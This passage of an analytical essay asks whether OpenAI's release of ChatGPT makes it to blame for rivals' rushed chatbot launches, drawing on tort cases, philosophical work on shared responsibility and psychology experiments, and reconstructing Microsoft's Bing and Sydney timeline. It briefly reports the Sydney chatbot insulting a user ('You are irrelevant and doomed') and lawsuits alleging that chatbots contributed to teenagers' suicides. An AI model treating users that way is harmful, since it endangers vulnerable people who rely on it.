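Another possible wrong is that OpenAI's management did not tell the nonprofit board about the launch. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes Helen Toner, a director at the time, as saying, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." According to *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, Altman replied that he had talked a lot with the board about a release plan, and that the model behind ChatGPT had been available for about eight months.

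Even if Toner's complaint is justified, a critic would need to show more, as *R v Hughes* (2013) illustrates. An unlicensed and uninsured man was driving carefully when another driver, overtired and high on heroin, swerved into him and died. The UK Supreme Court held that the unlicensed man had not caused the death, because there was nothing to criticise in how he drove. *Novus Actus and Beyond* reads the case as requiring that the dangers a rule guards against played a part in what happened. Boards exist partly to catch dangers that managers miss, but somebody who blames the rush on the board's ignorance has to show that better-informed directors would have considered Google's reaction and changed the launch because of it.

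The remaining charge is that OpenAI was wrong to provoke its rivals. If the danger that they would respond carelessly was a good enough reason not to launch, then the rush is the very harm that made the launch wrong, and section 449 fits the case. OpenAI's blame then depends on whether that danger was a good enough reason, given what OpenAI could foresee and that all competition foreseeably provokes somebody.

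### A contest on the radio

California's Supreme Court considered a provocation of this kind in *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc*, where Mosk (1975) wrote for a unanimous court. KHJ, a Los Angeles rock station, had 48 per cent of the area's teenage audience, against 13 per cent for its nearest rival, and wanted more listeners. On 16 July 1970 it sent a disc jockey known as The Real Don Steele around the area in a conspicuous red car and told listeners where he was heading. The first person to reach him and meet a condition, such as answering a question, won cash. One announcement put the prize at twenty-five dollars, and another advised listeners to get their kids out of the street.

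Robert Sentner, 17, and Marsha Baime, 19, drove separately to a cinema in Canoga Park and found that somebody had already claimed the prize, so each decided to follow Steele to his next stop. They competed for position behind him at up to 80 miles an hour, while the station announced that he was on the highway with money to give away. As Steele left the freeway, one of them forced another car onto the centre divider, where it overturned, killing the driver. Baime stopped to report the accident. Sentner paused to tell a police officer, then caught up with Steele and collected a prize.

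The dead man's wife and children sued. Sentner settled for the limit of his insurance, and a jury awarded $300,000 against Baime and the station. KHJ appealed, arguing that it was entitled to assume other people would drive with care. Mosk answered that nobody may assume this when he ought to anticipate carelessness. He stated a rule very close to section 449, and found that "reckless conduct by youthful contestants" was the hazard KHJ had created. Steele had testified that he had noticed cars following him from stop to stop. Nobody had been hurt before, but Mosk thought that if this were a defence, the first victim of any dangerous scheme could never recover damages.

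The station's liability depended on the danger being unreasonable as well as foreseeable. Mosk acknowledged that virtually every act carries some danger, and said that a danger is unreasonable when the gravity and likelihood of the harm outweigh the usefulness of the conduct. A high-speed chase can kill people, and KHJ could have entertained its listeners with a contest that kept them off the freeway. The court also left the verdict against Baime in place, so she remained responsible for how she drove even though the station was responsible for provoking her.

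Mosk rejected KHJ's warning that the ruling would make a department store liable whenever a customer got hurt hurrying to a "while-they-last" sale, and a college athletic department liable for a fan injured on the way to buy scarce tickets. He thought the comparison short-sighted because the hurry at a sale is "an incidental and unavoidable result of the scarcity" of the goods, whereas KHJ had set out to create a "competitive scramble" in which the chase itself was the attraction. KHJ also kept urging the contestants on in its live broadcasts.

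### ChatGPT and the "while-they-last" sale

By this standard, ChatGPT's launch looks like an ordinary sale. OpenAI offered no prize for a quick response, and a free website doesn't run out. KHJ budgeted about $40,000 for a month of promotions designed to be exciting, whereas OpenAI's launch was so quiet that many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't realise it had happened, according to the account that Willison posted.

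The comparison doesn't entirely favour OpenAI. Google feared losing its hold on search, which is more like chasing a single prize than hurrying to buy a cheap television. The people at risk from a careless chatbot were also bystanders, like the driver on the freeway. But if there was a rich reward for having a good chatbot first, it came from the market, not from OpenAI. Even if OpenAI knew its competitors would hurry, it didn't organise a race, just as a seller doesn't organise one by knowing that customers will hurry.

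Microsoft's unveiling of the new Bing in February 2023 was closer to KHJ's contest. Nadella's remark about making Google dance was a taunt aimed at one company. Google had announced Bard the day before, so the taunt can't explain the announcement, though it may have added to the pressure to open Bard to the public in March. Altman appeared on stage at the launch. If OpenAI deserves blame for goading Google, his part in that event is better evidence than anything OpenAI did in November.

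The audience also matters. Mosk stressed that KHJ's listeners were young, on holiday and bored, and that the station addressed them directly and repeatedly. Google's executives had lawyers, researchers and safety reviewers, and months to consult them. We might still predict that the executives would respond badly, since large companies often do. But we can reasonably demand more of them than of a 17-year-old listening to the radio, and an initiator is entitled to do the same.

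Lawsuits about chatbots and suicide resemble *Weirum* more than the rush does, because a chatbot talks to the person who comes to harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The ruling mainly concerned whether the app was a product and whether its output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had decided whether the boy's own act relieved the companies of liability. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, OpenAI argued in November 2025 that a 16-year-old's death resulted from his misuse of ChatGPT, which comes close to calling his conduct an intervening act. American courts traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act, with exceptions, such as when the defendant's conduct had left the person unable to resist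 the impulse. A court could relax that rule for chatbots without changing how it treats rival firms. A chatbot's user may be a child or in despair, and the company designs the product that answers him and owes him some care as a customer. Google was neither vulnerable nor OpenAI's customer, and the people it endangered were its own users.

### *Decoding Intentions* and Altman's objection

Critics of the rush have often claimed that ChatGPT's release caused it, without making a philosophical argument about blame. According to a press article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York, the release "probably pushed others to deployment". Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, described a "race to the bottom" in the same article, but she attributed it to "the push to retain dominance". That describes Google's motive in early 2023 better than OpenAI's,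 since OpenAI had no dominance to retain before ChatGPT.

The criticism that caused the most trouble came from Toner, who was still on OpenAI's board when she wrote *Decoding Intentions* (2023) with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Decoding Intentions* is meant to help policymakers judge what governments and companies intend to do with AI. It examines costly signals, which are statements or actions that mean the sender will lose something if it fails to keep its word. One of its three case studies concerns companies that release large language models.

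In that case study, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. OpenAI had published a "system card", a detailed account of risks, with GPT-4 in March 2023. They thought ChatGPT's release four months earlier had overshadowed the card as a sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety. They accepted that OpenAI had meant the release to be inconspicuous and that the underlying model was already in wide use. But they argued that the release had created a sense of urgency at rival companies, which tried to speed up or bypass their safety reviews.

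Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released one that was similarly capable. According to a paper that ConstableJelly (2023) quoted on a technology forum, this showed Anthropic's willingness to avoid "the kind of frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". Spurring corner-cutting is roughly what Feinberg means by triggering other people's choices. But it doesn't follow that OpenAI was at fault. ConstableJelly pointed out that the paper was about how policymakers can read companies' intentions, and nothing in the quoted passage required OpenAI to behave as Anthropic had.

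OpenAI could have released ChatGPT more slowly, with a waitlist for instance, much as Mosk suggested that KHJ could have run a safer contest. The contrast with Anthropic, which waited for somebody else to go first, also suggests what OpenAI might have done differently, but it is a less fair comparison. Anthropic's restraint was admirable, and it cost the company revenue, but its policy can't work as a general rule, because if every developer followed it, none of them would ever release anything. Its restraint therefore doesn't show that whoever goes first is to blame for how the others follow.

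Altman objected strongly to the paper. In an email that the New York Times saw and Futurism quoted, he said he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. He felt that he and Toner still disagreed about how much damage the paper had done, and wrote that any criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight". Axios (2023) noted that the dispute was reportedly one source of the tension that preceded his brief removal as chief executive that November. Toner later alleged that Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board. OpenAI didn't respond to Hetzner's request for comment.

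The quoted parts of the email concern the damage the paper might do and don't dispute that ChatGPT led rivals to cut corners, though a chief executive has some reason to worry when a director criticises the company in print during an investigation. Altman came closer to answering that charge when he explained why the board had not heard about the launch in advance. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* quotes him as saying, "We did not expect what happened to happen." He wasn't talking about Google, and the remark would matter as a defence against blame for the rush only if foreseeability matters. Under Hart and Honoré's rule, the blame would rest with the companies that chose to hurry even if OpenAI had expected the rush.

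## The case that each decider can carry full blame

Some philosophers think the fixed-sum view of blame is a mistake. If they are right, Google can be fully to blame for launching Bard too early without that settling how much blame OpenAI deserves. People who argue over which of the two companies is to blame for Bard often assume the fixed-sum view, and treat Google's fault as an excuse for OpenAI.

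A person can be fully to blame for something without being the only one to blame. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, counts a person as fully blameworthy if he has no excuse and his blame is in proportion to the badness he intended and foresaw. If two thieves plan and carry out a robbery together, each can meet this standard for the whole robbery.

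### A hundred shares of blame

On the fixed-sum view, we might give OpenAI 40 of 100 shares of the blame for the rush, and Microsoft and Google 30 each. If a fourth company had also rushed out a chatbot, we might give it 25 shares. Shrinking the others' shares in proportion would leave OpenAI with 30, and Microsoft and Google with 22.5 each. OpenAI's blame would then fall by a quarter because of another company's carelessness, even though OpenAI had released the same chatbot on the same day, knowing the same things.

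A defender could reply that a fourth company would make the rush worse, so OpenAI would have a smaller share of a larger harm. Forty per cent of two bad launches is 0.8 of a launch, and 30 per cent of three is 0.9. That is fair, but it doesn't help if the harm stays the same and only the excuses change. Suppose we learned that Microsoft's executives had relied on testing software with an undetectable fault, and so were blameless. Bing chat would be no better or worse, but somebody would have to take over Microsoft's 30 shares. If OpenAI and Google did so in proportion to their own shares, OpenAI's blame would rise from 40 to about 57. The defender could let the 30 shares lapse instead, but then blame would no longer be a fixed sum.

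### Zimmerman's argument and Kaiserman's bombs

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued against the fixed-sum view in two 1985 articles. In "Sharing Responsibility", he rejected the suggestion that "there is just so much responsibility to go around", as if it were a pie. Alex Kaiserman used the same image in "Responsibility and the 'Pie Fallacy'" (2021). They share a short argument, which can be set out in steps.

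1. How responsible a person is for an outcome depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the relations between them.
2. Whether somebody else is also responsible for the outcome is not one of those facts.
3. So nobody is less responsible for an outcome merely because somebody else is responsible for it too.

Other people can still affect your responsibility indirectly. If somebody slips you a drug that makes you violent, you are less responsible for what you do next because you have lost control of yourself. The same would be true if you had accidentally eaten berries that had that effect.

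In "Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility", Zimmerman concluded that there was "nothing special about intervening agents". He tentatively suggested that because other people's actions are often hard to foresee and control, the consequences of our own are too. On this account, Google's choice lessens OpenAI's blame only to the extent that it made the rush harder to predict or prevent.

Kaiserman agrees that later deciders aren't special but doubts this explanation. He thinks responsibility for an outcome has three dimensions: how much the person's act contributed to it, how freely he acted, and whether he could reasonably have foreseen it. To find out which of these a later decider affects, he compares three cases. In each, A plants a bomb outside V's house and lights the fuse. In the first, the bomb goes off and kills V. In the second, the fuse fizzles out, but B, who also hates V,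 happens to walk past and relights it. In the third, the fuse fizzles out and lightning relights it.

A seems less responsible for V's death if the fuse he lit fizzles out and B relights it than if the bomb simply goes off. A also seems less responsible if lightning relights the fuse. Lightning can't be responsible for anything, so B taking over some of A's responsibility doesn't seem to explain the difference. Lack of foresight doesn't explain it either, since A was hoping for V's death. Kaiserman's explanation is that when the bomb simply goes off, A's act is enough to kill V, given the circumstances, but when the fuse fizzles out, his act only contributes to a death that needs something else as well.

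A lot depends on what we include in "the circumstances". Kaiserman includes what is normal or proper, such as V being at home, but leaves out lightning strikes and a passer-by's murderous plans. If the later person had no reasonable alternative, we treat his act as part of the circumstances too. This neatly explains *Pagett*, where the police shot the gunman's hostage. If the officers had no reasonable alternative to firing back, the gunman had already done enough to bring about her death.

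This account helps OpenAI in the case of Bard. If Google could reasonably have kept Bard with its testers for longer, then ChatGPT's release was not enough to cause a careless launch, and OpenAI is at most partly responsible for it. Google is fully responsible, because its own decision was enough. Kaiserman therefore gives us a reason not to work out OpenAI's responsibility by subtracting Google's from 100%, but no reason to hold both companies fully responsible for Bard.

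He also distinguishes responsibility from blame. A worker who diverts a runaway trolley from a hundred people towards one is responsible for that person's death, but she deserves praise. Likewise, OpenAI could be partly responsible for Bard without being to blame, if there was nothing wrong with releasing ChatGPT. Someone who rejects the fixed-sum view can stop OpenAI from using Google's fault as an excuse, but still has to show that OpenAI did something wrong.

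### Full blame for somebody else's act

Blomberg goes further than Kaiserman and argues that an initiator can be fully to blame for what another person freely chooses to do. In his main example, which uses characters from the television series *The Wire*, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, and he tells Omar, believing there is an 80 per cent chance that Mouzone will die as a result. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and does so.

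Blomberg compares this with a case in which Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, again with an 80 per cent chance of success. In both cases Stringer freely moves his lips or his finger, knows what he is doing and acts out of ill will, and Mouzone dies in roughly the way Stringer intended. If that makes Stringer fully to blame when he fires the gun, Blomberg argues, it also makes him fully to blame when Omar kills Mouzone. Omar is also fully to blame, whereas nobody would blame the gun.

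The argument assumes that we can be to blame for results that are partly outside our control, such as whether a bullet hits its target. Some philosophers think we are to blame only for what we decide or try to do. But they too have little reason to treat Stringer differently in the two cases, since he tried equally hard to have Mouzone killed. Blomberg's reasoning also explains why it seems natural to blame Benjamin Field if he meant the whisky to kill Peter Farquhar.

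OpenAI's position is different because there is no good evidence that it released ChatGPT in order to make Google cut corners. Blomberg thinks that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's wrongdoing can plausibly be to blame for it, but less than fully. His argument therefore supports at most partial blame for OpenAI, because OpenAI didn't intend the wrongdoing. That blame would be no greater if Google turned out to have an excuse.

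### Dividing blame by causal contribution

There is still a case for dividing blame. Kaiserman imagines two assassins who shoot the same victim at the same moment. If either bullet alone would have killed him, neither assassin's presence reduces the other's blame. But if it took both bullets to kill him, each shot only contributed to his death. These contributions add up to a whole, like co-authors' contributions to a book, so the larger one is, the smaller the other must be. Someone who divides blame can therefore say that we should blame people for a result only to the extent that it was their doing, and that a joint result is not wholly anyone's doing.

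The weakening of safety habits across the industry may be a harm of this kind, since one careless company probably couldn't have changed what all the others considered normal. Bing chat may be another, because it needed both OpenAI's model and Microsoft's decision to launch it.

Zimmerman wouldn't make even this concession. He argued that every cause needs help, since a bullet kills only if nothing is in its way and the victim isn't wearing a bulletproof vest, and he saw no reason it should matter that some of the help comes from a person. Kaiserman replies that a second shot is a cause of the death, whereas the missing vest is just part of the background. But he adds that the first assassin's responsibility would be just as limited if the second gun had been lying on a shelf and had gone off by itself. So even where contributions add up, the second assassin's guilt doesn't reduce the first's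 responsibility. The first assassin may also be as blameworthy as if he had acted alone, because he thought his own bullet would be enough. Similarly, a company that releases a chatbot believing it might hurt people seems no less reckless if the harm turns out to need a competitor's help.

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern have proposed a formula for degrees of responsibility, which Kaiserman criticises. A person's degree is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed to make the result depend on what that person did. If a motion passes by 5 votes to 4, the result already depends on every vote in favour, so N is 0 and each supporter's degree is 1. If it passes by 9 votes to 0, four other people would have to switch sides first, so each supporter's degree is one fifth. This is quite plausible for voting, but if two assassins each fire a fatal bullet,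 the formula gives each of them a half, so a murderer could halve his responsibility by choosing a victim someone else was about to shoot.

Abrams's *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation* (2023) defends a legal version of the idea that blame can run out. It argues that lawyers should trace causes backwards from the injury and stop when they reach a set of causes sufficient to "absorb responsibility". A more distant cause is then excluded, however strong its connection with the harm, because no responsibility is left to trace. This may well describe what courts do when a defendant points to somebody closer to the injury. As an argument about moral blame, however, it assumes that there is a limited amount of responsibility to use up, which Zimmerman denies.

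### Why compensation is different

Compensation does come in a limited amount. A victim who has lost $10,000 should get $10,000, however many people wronged her, so courts need a way to decide who pays what. Kaiserman has questioned whether a person's payment should depend on how responsible others are, but most lawyers assume that the payments have to add up to the loss.

Suppose Ana, the first soup seller, did falsely tell Ben that an expert had approved his mushrooms. A court holds them both liable for their customers' medical bills of $10,000, and puts Ben's share at 70 per cent and Ana's at 30. Then Ben goes bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the customers can claim the whole $10,000 from Ana, who can try to recover $7,000 from Ben but will probably get nothing. Under proportionate liability, Ana pays $3,000 and the customers do not recover the other $7,000.

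Ana told the same lie in both cases but pays more than three times as much in one as in the other, so what someone has to pay is a poor measure of how much she is to blame. Joint and several liability does fit the idea that each wrongdoer can answer for the whole harm, since Ana can't turn the customers away by pointing at Ben. But much of its appeal is practical. If Ben can't pay, Ana should bear the loss rather than the people she helped to poison. The usual complaint is that a rich defendant who was slightly at fault may end up paying for everybody. OpenAI would have reason to make that complaint if a court put its share of the damages for Bard at 5 per cent, but that wouldn't make its moral fault 5 per cent of some total.

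### A discount for harm through other people

Someone who thinks Google's choice must make some difference could compromise by holding that harm that comes about through another person's choice counts against the initiator, but less than harm she does herself. Many people find this intuitive, but it is hard to justify. Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, quotes Sanford Kadish's admission that the origin of the view is "a bit mysterious". The philosopher Samuel Scheffler called it "an intuition in search of a foundation".

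Probability partly supports this view. Suppose that ChatGPT's release created a 50 per cent chance that Google would rush, and that a rushed chatbot has a 20 per cent chance of seriously hurting somebody. OpenAI's release then created a 10 per cent risk of harm through Google, while Google's launch created a 20 per cent risk. If riskier acts are worse, other things being equal, Google's launch was worse than OpenAI's release.

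As Bazargan-Forward notes, this doesn't always favour the initiator, because a single act can create risks through more than one person. If ChatGPT had tempted five companies, each with the same 50 per cent chance of rushing, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of their chatbots would seriously hurt somebody would be about 41 per cent, about twice the risk that any one of them would create by launching. These numbers are invented, but an initiator whose example many others may follow can't assume that its own act is less dangerous than any one of theirs.

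Bazargan-Forward's own proposal is to blame the later decider more instead of blaming the initiator less. For example, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages some property. By using the keys, the vandal makes the worker answerable for damage he never wanted. She therefore commits two wrongs, one against the property's owners and one against the worker, while he commits only one. If a gale had pushed the bulldozer into a wall, nobody would have wronged him. Bazargan-Forward leaves open whether the vandal's involvement also makes the worker's carelessness less bad.

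This argument fits the chatbot launches badly, because it applies when the later decider uses the initiator's act for a wrongful purpose that the initiator rejects. Google launched Bard in response to ChatGPT but didn't use ChatGPT to do it, and Bazargan-Forward sets aside whether it matters that an initiator supplied a motive instead of the means. Microsoft did use OpenAI's technology, but Sam Altman helped to unveil the result, so he could hardly complain that Microsoft had hijacked it. Blomberg also mentions that an initiator may wrong the later decider, as Stringer may have wronged Omar by turning him into a murderer. If so, OpenAI might have wronged Google by prompting it to launch Bard.

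Philosophers of war are especially interested in the discount because so much of the harm in a war comes through other people's choices. A government that sends weapons to a besieged city may know that the besiegers will respond by shelling civilians. If those deaths counted fully against the government, an aggressor could make it wrong to help almost anybody by threatening reprisals. If they didn't count at all, the government could ignore them when deciding what to send. A discount avoids both results, though it is hard to say how large the discount should be.

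On Jeff McMahan's influential account, people who wrongfully endanger others can forfeit their own protection, so that we may harm them, within limits, if that is necessary to prevent the danger. Bazargan-Forward applies this to a man who throws his gun collection out of his car window in a crime-ridden part of town to get rid of it. If a criminal picks up one of the guns and we can prevent a murder only by hurting the man who threw it away, we may hurt him more than we could hurt a passer-by, even though the murder would be the criminal's free choice.

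McMahan's account also has a comparative side, which looks more like the fixed-sum view. If we can stop a threat only by killing either A or B, and A is more responsible for it, then arguably we may kill only A, however responsible B is. The comparison matters here because somebody has to bear a loss, as in the compensation cases, whereas we don't have to choose between blaming OpenAI and blaming Google.

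Other writers on self-defence separate responsibility and liability further. Victor Tadros argues that we may sometimes kill a person to avert a threat for which he is not responsible, if he is culpable enough in relation to it. If Tadros is right, someone who shows that another person's choice relieves him of responsibility for a harm may not escape much liability. Helen Frowe argues that a later decider who diverts a trolley to save ten people is equally responsible for the one death whether a villain set the trolley rolling or it ran away by accident, because his reasons for diverting it are the same. In the same way, if Google faced strong commercial pressure in early 2023, the pressure excuses it to the same extent whether it came from a rival's product or from a general change in customer demand.

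### How people judge these chains

Psychologists have tested how people judge such chains since at least 1981, when Frank Fincham and Thomas Shultz published an early study. *Causal Superseding*, by Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, describes this and other studies in which people judged how far each person in a chain had caused a harm. Participants rated the first person as less of a cause when the second acted voluntarily rather than involuntarily, much as Hart and Honoré would have predicted.

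Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, asked people to rate cause and blame in sequences of events that ended badly. In one experiment they varied whether an act was intentional and where it came in the sequence. People gave higher ratings to intentional acts than to unintentional ones or physical events, and higher ratings to later events than to earlier ones. In another experiment they varied intention and foreseeability, and people rated highly foreseeable acts as more causal and more blameworthy. It makes sense for blame to depend on intention and foreseeability. It is harder to see why coming later should matter in itself, but a general tendency to rate later events higher would make us more willing to blame Google than OpenAI.

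Kominsky and colleagues tested whether one person's misbehaviour makes another person seem less of a cause. They started from *Carter v. Towne*, an American case of 1870 in which a shopkeeper sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt put it where they knew the child could reach it, and the court held that their negligence prevented the sale from being the cause of the child's injuries. In the experiments, people recruited online read short stories in which two people's actions led to an outcome. The first person always behaved properly, while the second either behaved properly or broke a rule. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the first person had caused the outcome.

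| Story | People recruited | Rating if the other person behaved properly | Rating if the other person broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sue buys one of a pair of bookends, and Bill buys or steals the other | 60 | 4.40 | 3.37 |
| Suzy and Billy log in to a computer together, which deletes some emails | 120 | 4.12 | 2.13 |
| Suzy and Billy enter a room, and it takes two people to set off an alarm | 240, with the next story | 4.11 | 2.46 |
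| Suzy and Billy enter a room, and one person is enough to set off the alarm | 240, with the previous story | 4.62 | 4.53 |

People don't seem to divide a fixed sum between the two agents, although some of the totals barely change. Bill's and Sue's ratings add up to 9.20 if he buys his bookend and 9.34 if he steals it, and the totals for the computer are 8.09 and 8.11. But when one person was enough to set off the alarm, Billy's disobedience made no real difference to Suzy's rating. To explain this, Kominsky and colleagues suggest that when somebody breaks a rule, we imagine what would have happened if he had obeyed it. Without Billy, Suzy couldn't have set off an alarm that needed two people, but she would still have set off one that needed a single person. This is very close to Kaiserman's distinction between assassins who each fired a fatal bullet and assassins whose bullets were fatal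 only together.

Suzy's rating also fell, from 4.27 to 2.90, in a version where the deleted emails contained viruses and everybody had reason to be pleased, so the participants weren't just making excuses for an innocent person. The pattern may reflect a sensible way of thinking about causes. If people applied it to Bard, they would ask whether ChatGPT's release would have led to a careless launch if Google had followed its normal review, and they would probably rate OpenAI as less of a cause. But that wouldn't settle whether OpenAI is to blame, because the participants were asked only about causation, and Suzy did nothing wrong in any of the stories, whereas OpenAI's critics think OpenAI did act wrongly.

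If we see somebody as more of a cause because he broke a rule, our causal judgements are already partly moral. The legal realists, American scholars who were sceptical of judges' stated reasons, went further. *Proximate Cause Explained* describes them as claiming that judges use the language of causation to disguise moral judgements. The essay rejects that claim. Even if the essay is right, people's ratings of who caused what may not be independent evidence about who is to blame.

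The clearest sign of a bias comes from Cushman (2008), who studied people who try to cause harm and fail. Suppose a man poisons his neighbour's tea but the neighbour never drinks it. Cushman found that people blame and punish someone like this less if something unrelated then causes the harm, such as a tree falling on the neighbour and killing him, than if no harm occurs. The poisoner's act and intention are the same in both cases, and the neighbour is worse off when the tree falls, so it is very hard to justify going easier on the poisoner. Cushman's explanation is that we judge in two ways. One starts from a harm and looks for whoever caused it, and the other starts from an act and examines the state of mind behind it. When the neighbour dies, we look for the cause of his death, and we blame the poisoner less because he didn't cause it. Prochownik, Wiegmann and Horvath point out in *Blame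 Blocking and Expertise Effects Revisited* that this tendency conflicts with criminal law. It also resembles the problem with the hundred shares, because something unrelated to the poisoner reduces his blame.

People make allowances for later deciders too. Murray and Lombrozo replicated the finding that people hold someone less responsible if another person manipulated him. Kaiserman would agree that he is less responsible if the manipulator had bypassed his reasoning, as a hypnotist might, but not if the manipulator had merely given him a reason to act. A successful product gives competitors reasons to respond and leaves them free to think about whether to do so.

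In the experiments that bear most directly on the discount, Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009, *Dirty work, clean hands*) tested whether people are more lenient when somebody powerful causes harm through others. People were more lenient under conditions that favoured intuitive judgement, but not when they could compare direct and indirect harm side by side. A further experiment suggested that, on reflection, people did treat indirect harm more leniently if the indirectness was a sign that the person had less foreknowledge or control. This is roughly what Zimmerman's account would recommend, and a good reason to regard a discount for indirectness alone as a bias.

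OpenAI's situation differs from the ones Paharia and colleagues had in mind, because a powerful person who has somebody else do his dirty work usually wants it done. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) also deals with people who set a goal and others who carry it out, but Google was not carrying out OpenAI's goals. OpenAI did not have that kind of control over its rival, so it has a better claim to leniency than a boss who delegates, though how much better depends on what it could have foreseen.

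## Did ChatGPT cause the Bing and Bard launches?

All these views about OpenAI's blame assume that ChatGPT's release affected what Microsoft and Google did. If Microsoft would have released the same chatbot on the same day anyway, then ChatGPT's release had no connection to the Bing launch that Microsoft's free choice could break, and OpenAI needs no excuse for that launch.

ChatGPT's release could have led a company to launch a chatbot it would otherwise never have launched, to launch a planned one earlier, or to check one less carefully. The best evidence that ChatGPT brought a launch forward would be a schedule from before 30 November 2022 that we could compare with the actual dates. Neither company appears to have published one, so we rely on when the work began, what people said at the time, and what executives have said since.

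### From ChatGPT to Bing

Microsoft had the idea of a Bing chatbot before ChatGPT existed. It had been working on a "Bing Concierge Bot" since at least 2016, according to *Could OpenAI's ChatGPT make Microsoft's long-rumored Bing chatbot a reality?* (Foley, 2023). The project went quiet, then re-emerged in 2021, and over the next two years some Bing users saw an experimental chatbot pop up.

The chatbot that Microsoft launched in February 2023 used a newer model than ChatGPT did. Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search and AI, wrote that OpenAI had shared its next-generation model with the company in the summer of 2022. He called it "game-changing" and much more powerful than GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, and said that seeing it inspired his team to explore how to build it into Bing. The team then developed Prometheus, which turns a user's question into a series of Bing searches and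 gives the results to the model to make its answers more accurate and up to date. Satya Nadella also said that he first saw the model that summer, in a Bloomberg interview on the day of the launch that TechCentral republished. In March, Microsoft confirmed that the model was GPT-4 (Fortune, 2023).

Ribas and Nadella had a motive for telling the story this way, since Microsoft would rather not look like an imitator of ChatGPT. But the timing supports them. It would have been very hard to build Prometheus, redesign the search page and test the result in the 69 days between ChatGPT's release and the new Bing's launch, and Ribas mentions "several months in the lab". Also, on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had become rude and replied, "You are irrelevant and doomed."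 Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resemble what Kevin Roose and others saw in February, and Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor to the new Bing.

Sources disagree about when Microsoft began testing Sydney. A spokesperson told The Verge that tests began in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". Microsoft's statement to Futurism, quoted in Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It*, gave the date only as "more than a year ago". Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, said Sydney had been running "in several markets for a year". Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago* put the tests in India and Indonesia between November 2022 and January 2023. Most of these accounts are consistent if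 Microsoft started with a small test in India and later added countries and newer models, but the Digital Trends dates are too late to be the start.

The disagreement about which model Microsoft used is more serious. In a June 2024 New York Times story reprinted by the NZ Herald, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described a 2022 test in India of a new version of Bing, which Microsoft allegedly ran without the required safety approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. A Microsoft spokesperson, Frank Shaw, said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. According to Windows Central, the Wall Street Journal later reported that the model was GPT-4. The New Yorker reported the same in April 2026. Microsoft then confirmed it, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing,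 report claims*. However, the New Yorker passage that Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #16* calls the model "an early version of ChatGPT".

If Microsoft did confirm it, Shaw's denial was wrong, which is a reason to be wary of the company's other statements about Sydney. But by all of these accounts except Digital Trends', Microsoft was testing a chatbot on members of the public well before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the release was almost certainly not a but-for cause of Microsoft's decision to build one.

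People use the name "ChatGPT" for both OpenAI's technology and the product it released in November, so the effects of the two are easy to confuse. Press reports in January 2023 that Microsoft would add ChatGPT to Bing were about the technology. OpenAI was a but-for cause of Bing chat as it actually was because it gave Microsoft a model in the summer, not because it released a chatbot in the autumn. Without an OpenAI model, Bing chat would have been a different and probably much worse product.

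ChatGPT may still have moved the launch date. On 3 January The Information, a technology news site, reported that the new Bing could arrive before the end of March, according to Reuters' *Microsoft aims for AI-powered version of Bing* (2023). Microsoft launched it on 7 February, more than seven weeks before the end of March, but that date is consistent with the report and so doesn't show that Microsoft sped up the launch. ChatGPT had also been out for nearly five weeks by the time of the report, so Microsoft may already have taken it into account in its plan.

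An Ars Technica report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Launched Bing Chatbot Despite OpenAI Warning It Wasn't Ready*, attributes the rush partly to Microsoft executives who had "misgivings about the timing of ChatGPT's launch", citing the Wall Street Journal's sources. Microsoft was still building OpenAI's technology into Bing when ChatGPT came out, and some employees worried that it was drawing attention away from Bing. Others were surprised at how quickly OpenAI had launched, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. This gives Microsoft a motive for hurrying, but resentment over ChatGPT's timing doesn't show that Microsoft changed Bing's launch date. Some employees also thought that Bing could learn from how the public used ChatGPT, which is as good a reason to wait as to hurry.

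Microsoft was already in a hurry before ChatGPT came out. In October 2022 it cut its ethics and society team, which had about 30 people at its largest, to roughly seven. In a meeting after the cut, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that the pressure from Nadella and Kevin Scott was "very very high" to get OpenAI's newest models "into customers hands at a very high speed". Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes him from a recording and places the meeting about five months before 6 March 2023, or early October. His remarks are better evidence than Ribas's or Nadella's accounts because he wasn't speaking to the public and had no need to defend a launch that hadn't happened. At most, ChatGPT may have brought forward, perhaps by weeks, a launch that Microsoft's leaders already wanted very soon.

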